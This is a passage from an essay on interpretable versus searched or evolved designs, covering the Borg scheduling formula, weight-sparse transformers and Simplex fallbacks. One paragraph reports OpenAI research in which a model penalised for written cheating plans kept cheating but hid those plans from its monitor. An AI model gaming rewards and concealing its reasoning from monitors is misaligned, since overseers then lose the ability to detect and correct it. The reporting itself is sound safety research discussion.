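| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |

The most accurate model was readable. It calculates a patient's risk by adding separate contributions from factors such as age and blood pressure, and a doctor can look at a graph of each one. Chance may explain some of the small differences between the models, but there is no sign that readability reduced accuracy.

The graphs also showed that asthma appeared to lower pneumonia patients' risk of death. Hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A system that relied on this pattern to decide which patients were safe to send home could have killed people. Testing on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the pattern was real in those records. Because the model was readable, doctors could find the asthma term and remove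 it.

Finding a good interpretable model can take more work than training a black box. Standard methods build a decision tree one question at a time, but finding the best small tree or rule list is a hard combinatorial problem. Flint concluded that the real trade-off is between interpretability and ease of implementation. Researchers do much of that work once, when they develop the algorithm, and can then use the algorithm on many datasets.

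### Images and language

Rudin's argument is much weaker for images. A pixel means almost nothing on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels can't describe a cat. A decision tree trained on raw pixels classifies about 88% of handwritten digits correctly, while small neural networks designed for images exceed 99%.

Rudin's group has tried to make image networks easier to interpret by having them compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might classify a bird by matching its head and wing to examples of that species, and a person can check whether the matches look sensible. But the layers that decide which parts look alike are ordinary neural-network layers and remain opaque.

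Language is harder still, since nobody has built a small, readable model that can translate or answer questions nearly as well as a neural network. One reader of Flint's essay suggested a reason, using the example of turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Doing this well takes a lot of information about both animals, probably more than a person can keep in mind at once. A readable design might still exist, but it would contain far more information than a list of rules.

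### Programs and weights

A candidate's form can affect its readability more than whether a search or a person produced it. One of the most valuable programs AlphaEvolve has found is a formula short enough to explain here in full.

Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to avoid stranding resources. If a machine runs out of memory, for example, its spare processors are useless until a job finishes. For each machine with room for a new job, let c be the share of the free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of the free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine a score of

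−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours machines with higher scores. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 20 processors and 80 GB free scores −2.2, and one with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 20 processors but only 10 GB free scores about −9, because the job would leave 18 processors free but only 2 GB of memory. Borg excludes machines without enough room before scoring the rest, so a bad score could waste capacity but couldn't overload a machine.

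Google chose this rule over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, which would have stored its decisions in neural network weights. The rule performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after the launch agreed with the simulator. Google DeepMind reports a gain of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

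Google gave up no performance for readability in this case, so its choice doesn't show how much it would have given up. Google has also put a trained model into the same scheduler, Borg. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes how engineers compiled the model into Borg so that they could test and release it like any other code change. The model's median response time was 9 microseconds. So engineers can sometimes use a model with opaque weights in critical infrastructure, if they can test it and limit the damage from its mistakes.

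A neural network is hard to interpret because it performs billions of multiplications and nothing marks the parts that matter, even though each multiplication is easy to follow and the weights describe the calculation as completely as source code does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the result "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, so a single neuron is involved in several unrelated jobs.

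Picking out the largest weights is not a reliable way to find the connections that matter. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reported on virtual weights, which are effective connection strengths calculated from a transformer's ordinary weights. Both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% barely affected the loss, so someone reading the raw weights could study connections that do almost nothing and miss ones that matter.

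Evolved programs are easier to read partly because language models learned to code from programs people wrote for each other, so the models use familiar functions and variable names. Cheng and colleagues understood the main ideas in all of their evolved programs. They recognised one method for duplicating busy experts as Hamilton's apportionment, a rule for dividing seats in the US Congress. If the loads entitle three experts to 4.6, 3.3 and 2.1 of ten copies, the rule first gives them 4, 3 and 2, then gives the last copy to the first expert, which has the largest remainder. In their work on repairing faulty network measurements, ideas from evolved programs helped people design a better algorithm by hand.

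### The length of evolved programs

Readable code becomes less useful as programs get longer. In Cheng and colleagues' ten tasks, the evolved programs averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve, 406 with GEPA and 458 with ShinkaEvolve. The language model mattered about as much, with averages of 289 lines for Gemini 3 and 461 for GPT-5. An engineer can review a few hundred lines in an afternoon, but that takes far more effort than checking a one-line formula, and a search may produce a new version every few hours.

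Longer code also leaves more room for bugs. On the network-control task, GPT-5's longer programs had memory errors, such as using data after deleting it, that Gemini's shorter ones did not. Cheng and colleagues also report that a 174-line program from OpenEvolve for repairing network measurements generalised better than an 868-line one from GEPA.

That comparison mixes the effect of length with the effect of the framework. On the same task, GPT-5 wrote longer programs than Gemini on average (574 lines against 310), yet GEPA scored higher with GPT-5 (0.916 against 0.850). Cheng and colleagues accept that length alone doesn't determine quality. GPT-5 did better with GEPA on tasks that combined several techniques, where its programs were three to four times as long and had many more helper functions. Splitting a program into functions adds lines but can make it easier to understand.

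Cheng and colleagues recommend a penalty for each line of code, mainly to discourage programs that memorise the test cases. If the penalty were 0.0002 per line, a 400-line program that scores 0.90 would drop to 0.82, while a 150-line program that scores 0.86 would drop to 0.83 and rank higher. They did not test how such a penalty affects the results.

Some older evidence comes from genetic programming, where programs tend to accumulate useless code. Terence Soule and James Foster found in 1998 that length penalties often lowered average performance, but the average combined populations that failed completely with others that produced shorter programs without losing performance. A safer approach may be to shorten only the winning program and then test it again, much as Lion's redundant lines were removed by hand.

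### Weight-sparse transformers

A search can also favour readable neural networks by limiting their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

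The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its loss at a fixed target. They call what remains a circuit. When sparse and dense models had the same overall loss on Python code, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

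The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that the model would fail on very long lists, because the extra text would dilute the average. The model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. Ordinary tests with short lists would miss this failure.

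With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

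This partly fits Rudin's view, because a more readable model with the same accuracy did exist, but finding and running it took more resources. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have to accept a much weaker model to get that readability, so it would still face a trade-off between performance and interpretability when the extra resources needed are this large.

A follow-up paper, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), reproduced the main results but also presented evidence that the small circuits differ from the model's true computation. This is a risk because the procedure that removes parts searches for the smallest circuit with a good score, and that circuit may do the task in a way the whole model does not.

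Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of choosing tasks. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. To pass, the rule had to undo at least 75% of the damage this way, and putting the weight back everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of it.

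| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | Sparse | 15% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Same architecture as Drori's model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because those models share an architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable short description. Results from vision models are less encouraging. Sparse vision models had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but their neurons weren't consistently easier to interpret.

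### Does search produce modules?

Flint's claim that a search normally returns tangled designs started a dispute about whether such pressure is necessary. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that evolution is a search and has produced highly modular organisms. He expected deep learning to produce fairly modular minds too, because a search can improve one module without disturbing the others.

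Two experiments with small evolved networks help answer this question. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits to work out whether X differs from Y and Z differs from W. When the goal stayed fixed, the successful circuits were tangled. When the researchers switched the "and" to "or" or back again every 20 generations, the circuits evolved one module to compare X and Y, another to compare Z and W, and a third to combine the answers. Only the third module then had to change after each switch.

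In a 2013 experiment, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson kept the goal fixed but added a penalty for each connection. Their networks took eight pixels as input and output whether there was an object on both the left and the right. With the penalty, 56% of runs produced networks with separate modules for the two sides, compared with none when selection was on performance alone. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed slightly better, so modularity did not reduce performance on this small problem.

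Flint was therefore right about searches that reward only performance, at least in these experiments. Ngo was right that search can produce modules, but it did so only when goals changed or connections were penalized. Animals face both pressures, which may be why they have distinct organs. Gao and colleagues' limit on nonzero weights works much like a penalty on connections and had a similar effect on circuits, though its drawbacks were far greater.

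Flint accepted that search can produce modules but said people also need an accurate description of what each one does. Trees are modular, yet biologists are still working out how they function after centuries of study. Another reader pointed out that engineered products have the same problem, since Isaac Newton could have learned little from a pile of smartphones. Flint agreed that interpretability depends on both a product and its documentation, and thought Newton could have understood a smartphone if it had come with the background knowledge.

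### Searching for an explanation as well

If the problem is missing documentation, a search could look for a design and its explanation together. Christiano objected that the explanation still wouldn't be what made the design work.

Mike Wu and colleagues had built something close to this in 2017. They trained neural networks to make medical predictions, with a penalty that favoured networks whose answers a small decision tree could imitate. On one task, the tree agreed with the network on 85% to 90% of test cases. But the network doesn't use the tree to calculate its answers, and the tree can't explain the 10% to 15% of cases where the two disagree. Flint was disappointed that the penalty made the network's answers resemble a tree's, but not its internal structure.

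An evolved program is a better case, because the readable code is also what runs. If someone works out from the scheduling formula that it favours balanced machines, they have understood the actual mechanism. The comments that a language model writes beside the code are different. A false comment doesn't change the program's score, so the search has no way to remove it. (People can rely on a formally proved property without understanding the program at all, but only for that property.)

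Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed using interpretability tools during training instead of only afterwards. An overseer would use the tools to check that the network meets some internal condition, such as not planning to deceive anyone, and training would reward networks that pass. This partly answers Christiano's objection, because the explanation would influence which network training selects.

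If an interpretability check becomes part of the evaluator, the search can exploit it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw this happen in 2025, although they were checking a model's written reasoning, not its weights. They penalised the model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in that reasoning. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its plans, which made the monitor less useful.

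A limit on the number of connections is harder to cheat because anyone can count the nonzero weights. But it only guarantees fewer weights to study, and a person could still incorrectly explain what those weights do.

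## How can one system combine searched and engineered parts?

A company might run an open mixture-of-experts language model for paying customers. Each request includes a key that identifies the customer. The service checks what the key permits, turns the text into tokens, runs the model on a cluster of GPUs, turns the new tokens back into text, and adds the usage to the customer's bill. A search could improve some of this code, but other parts have to be right every time. Engineers can combine searched and engineered parts in at least four ways, each of which stops errors from spreading differently.

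### Search inside a fixed interface

An interface fixes what a piece of code receives and what it must return. The search can change anything behind the interface, and the surrounding code can check the output.

Some customers ask the model the same question about every row of a table, such as whether each film review is positive. When a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, the server can reuse its earlier calculations for that text. The order of the rows, and of the fields within each row, therefore affects how much computation the job takes. Even a table with three rows and three fields has 1,296 possible orders.

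Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve to rewrite the function that chooses the table's order, starting from a published method. The search took about an hour and cost less than $7. The new function allowed about as much reuse as the published one and ran about three times as fast. Because the function only rearranges the table, the service can check that every row still holds the same values before using the result. With that check, a bad order wastes computation but can't lose a customer's data.

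The interface doesn't protect any property that this check leaves out. For example, a language model may answer differently when the same fields come in a different order, but the evaluator measured reuse and running time, not the answers. Checking outputs is also less reliable for parallel code. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a search produced a fast data store with a data race, where two threads could use the same memory without coordinating. The researchers found the race only by inspecting the code.

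### Calling an exact tool

A language model can leave exact work to an ordinary program. In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues tested this with a method called PAL, in which the model turns a word problem into a short Python program and a Python interpreter calculates the answer. On a standard set of school-level problems, the model Codex got 72% right with PAL and about 66% when it did the arithmetic itself. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell to about 61% with PAL and below 25% without it.

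The interpreter removed most of the arithmetic errors, but 28% of the answers to the original problems were still wrong. An interpreter runs a program as written, even if the program is based on a misreading of the question.

When a customer asks a service's chatbot how many tokens they used in March, the chatbot looks up the total in the billing database. If the model requests April instead, the database returns the correct total for the wrong month. If the model supplies another customer's account number, the service also leaks private data. Engineers can prevent the leak by having the database tool take the account number from the customer's login instead of from the model. The login can't supply the month, but the service can display the month beside the total, where the customer might notice a mistake.

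Systems without AI also fail when a correct program receives wrong inputs. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied five years of major outages in a large cloud company's network. The most common cause, behind over a third of the outages, was incorrect input to the program that plans routes. In one outage, a faulty update built the map of the network before all the routers had replied, so the map lacked about a third of the real capacity. The planner found the best routes for that map, and the real network became congested. The existing checks missed the error because they only confirmed that the map and each region in it weren't empty.

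CrossCheck compares the planner's inputs with independent measurements. For example, the traffic that one router sends down a link should match what the router at the other end receives. Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck alongside the real network for four weeks. It raised no false alarms and caught the only bad input known to have occurred. One incident is too few to estimate how many bad inputs it would miss, but in simulations it detected every case in which the estimated traffic was wrong by 5% or more. They kept CrossCheck simple and separate from the control software so that the two would be less likely to share a bug.

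### A simple fallback

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers work out a recovery region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor accepts a command from the complex controller only if the system will still be in that region afterwards. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which normally flies with control software written for it but has a backup based on the 747's older, simpler software.

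Evolutionary search can produce the complex controller. Suppose an evolved policy decides how many requests the language-model service runs at once on a GPU. Each request needs more memory as its answer gets longer, up to 2 GB, and the GPU has 60 GB available. The fallback is to accept no new requests and let the current ones finish. Thirty running requests can need at most 60 GB, so the fallback can't run out of memory. The monitor therefore refuses a 31st concurrent request whatever the evolved policy proposes, which means the safety argument doesn't depend on how the policy works.

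However, the guard can be too cautious. If requests average 0.5 GB, 30 of them fill only a quarter of the memory. A fallback that pauses some requests and resumes them later would allow more at once, but would be harder to verify.

Google uses a similar arrangement to cool its data centres. As DeepMind described it in 2018, neural networks choose new settings every five minutes, and a local control system checks the settings against safety limits before applying them. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes to conventional rules. Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, even though the operators deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range. DeepMind did not say that anyone had formally verified the backup rules, so this is a looser version of Simplex.

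A Simplex guard protects only the property that engineers built it for. The evolved policy could stay within the memory limit and still leave one customer waiting for an hour. The guarantee also fails if its assumptions are wrong, for example if some requests can grow to 3 GB. Some tasks, such as writing the model's answers, have no small verified program to fall back on.

### Rewriting what a search found

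Engineers can also study a searched design and write their own version, as Cheng and colleagues did for repairing faulty network measurements. Suppose router A reports sending 100 units of traffic to router B, while B reports receiving 0 and passing on 60 and 40. B must have received the traffic it passed on, so the 0 is probably wrong. A repair program uses relations like this to correct the measurements and estimate how reliable each correction is.

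Cheng and colleagues evolved such programs using hints from the 2024 paper that introduced the problem. The best program scored 95% on both repairs and confidence estimates, compared with 86% and 65% for the published method. The evolved program averaged nearby measurements to reduce noise and estimated confidence in a separate step. The researchers then used ideas from the evolved programs to design a better algorithm by hand, though they don't report its score.

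Rewriting an evolved program limits errors because only ideas that somebody understands reach the final version. If part of the evolved program works only by exploiting the evaluator, an engineer who tries to explain it has a good chance of noticing. But the engineer may misunderstand why the program works and leave out something important. If the same simulator tests the evolved and rewritten programs, its flaws affect both. Cheng and colleagues' measurements contained artificial errors, and real routers may fail in other ways.

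### Sutton's case against hand-built knowledge

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that methods based on search and learning usually end up outperforming methods based on engineered knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what people knew about the task. This helped for a while, but search and learning worked better as computation became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should focus on methods that keep improving with more computation, and stop building in their own discoveries.

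The roboticist Rodney Brooks soon replied that successful learning systems still contain a lot of human design. For example, image networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture partly because people designed their early layers to process every position the same way.

Sutton's argument is about knowledge of how to solve a problem, but most systems also contain requirements, which define what counts as a solution. In the language-model service, "put the next busiest expert on the least loaded GPU" is knowledge about the solution, while "every expert needs at least one copy" is a requirement. A larger search may find a better placement rule, but no search can discover that the company gives charities a discount, or that a contractor lost access yesterday, unless somebody records it.

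Expert placement fits Sutton's argument well. Engineers had worked out the zigzag rule themselves in the private version that Cheng and colleagues used as a baseline. OpenEvolve started from the slower public algorithm and found the same rule in about five hours, for under $10, then improved on it. The language models probably had not seen the private version.

Cheng and colleagues' other searches give mixed evidence on whether human hints help:

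- On the spot-instance task, starting from a simple policy gave better results than starting from the best published one.
- On a task about ordering database transactions, a hint about batching led to worse designs. Without the hint, the search found a policy that was 30% faster.
- On expert placement, one search stalled after 12 iterations until the researchers suggested dividing copies in proportion to load, which raised the score by 28%.
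- On table reordering, a search that started from a very simple program never learned to order the fields differently for each row.

Sutton's claim is about the long run. Most of these searches were short, so they can't show whether the hints would still matter with a thousand times more computation.

For attention kernels and layer structure, search has mostly built on engineers' ideas. Engineers found how to calculate attention in small blocks, so the chip never has to store the full table of relations between words. Searches then made kernels faster. The Berkeley group's blog, ADRS, reports that GPU code evolved at the software company Datadog ran up to 1.6 times as fast as models optimised by a standard compiler. More computation may eventually let searches find new structures too.

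Billing and access control consist almost entirely of requirements, so Sutton's argument hardly applies to them. Zheng and colleagues doubt that stronger models will remove the need for precise requirements, because ordinary language will stay ambiguous and a more capable agent may exploit subtler gaps. In their proposal, a designer chooses a data store's operations and guarantees from a reviewed library, a search generates the code, and a proof checker checks the code against those choices. Early experiments support the plan, but the system is unfinished.

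### Assigning the parts of the service

| Component | Method | Checker | Cost of an error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert placement | Search | Every expert has a copy; measured speed and balance | Idle GPUs until operators restore the old rule | Scores are cheap and give partial credit |
| Attention kernels | Both | Comparison with a slow, trusted kernel; timing | Worse answers for every customer | Engineers derive the method and search fits it to the chip |
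| Layer structure | Both | Accuracy on held-out tests; speed on the chip | A wasted training run | Full evaluations cost too much for a wide search |
| Tokenizer round trips | Engineering | Proof, plus tests of the code | Corrupted text | A simple design guarantees the result |
| Usage billing | Engineering | Comparison of two independent token counts | Wrong charges and refunds | The code is mostly requirements |
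| Access control | Engineering | Proofs about the access rules | Leaked data | Nobody can undo a leak |

A tokenizer round trip means turning text into tokens and back, which should return the original text exactly. A common kind of tokenizer starts with the text's individual bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces. If "un" and "able" become "unable", the joined text is the same as before, so no sequence of merges can change it. The guarantee holds for any list of allowed merges, which means that a program can learn the list from data. (It doesn't hold if the tokenizer also tidies the text first, for instance by removing extra spaces.)

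Converting a model's tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. A model may write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able", while the tokenizer would turn the finished word into one. A billing program that re-tokenized the text would then charge for one token instead of two. The service should record each token as the model produces it and compare the GPU servers' count with a separate count made where the answer leaves the system. At 10 million requests a day, an error in one request in 1,000 would mean 10,000 wrong charges.

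Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules, is an example of engineering with proofs. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. They also compare the production code with the model on large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs can't show whether a customer's rules match what the customer intended.

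### Comparing the costs

A rough calculation can help to decide whether a search is worthwhile:

- cost of search = number of candidates × price of each + hours spent on the evaluator × hourly wage
- cost of engineering = (hours of design + hours of verification) × hourly wage

For expert placement, suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. If a search tries 100 candidates at 15 cents each, and an engineer spends 24 hours building the evaluator and reviewing the winner, the total is $15 + $2,400 = $2,415. If an engineer instead spends 80 hours designing an algorithm by hand and 16 verifying it, the total is $9,600. The 15 cents and the 24 hours are in line with Cheng and colleagues' searches, but the other figures are illustrative.

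| Change in the assumptions | Search | Engineering | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,415 | $9,600 | Search |
| The evaluator takes 120 hours | $12,015 | $9,600 | Engineering |
| Each candidate also needs an $80 benchmark | $10,415 | $9,600 | Engineering |
| A quick test rejects 90% before that benchmark | $3,215 | $9,600 | Search |
| Engineers know a good design, so all their work takes 16 hours | $2,415 | $1,600 | Engineering |
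| The searched design adds a 1% risk of a $1 million loss | $12,415 | $9,600 | Engineering |

The language model's fees hardly affect the choice in the original case. Even at ten times the price, the candidates would cost only $150. The evaluator matters much more, because the choice reverses if it takes more than about 96 hours. This could easily happen with billing, where a complete evaluator would need to include the correct charge for every discount, refund and interrupted answer.

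Verification can also change how searched and engineered designs compare. Zheng and colleagues cite an operating system whose proof was 13 times as long as its code, and in their own experiments, writing proofs used far more tokens than writing programs. If both designs need a proof, the comparison should include the work of proving each, and a tangled searched design may be harder to prove correct.

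The calculation also assumes that the search succeeds. In Cheng and colleagues' first study, a 12-hour search for a better way to compress a language model only adjusted the numbers in an existing method and gained very little. If a failed search leaves nothing useful, the company pays for both the search and the engineering. With the original figures, trying the search first is still cheaper on average if it has more than about a 25% chance of success ($2,415/$9,600). If the company reuses the evaluator, later searches cost little more than the candidates and a review of the winner, so a lower chance of success may be enough.
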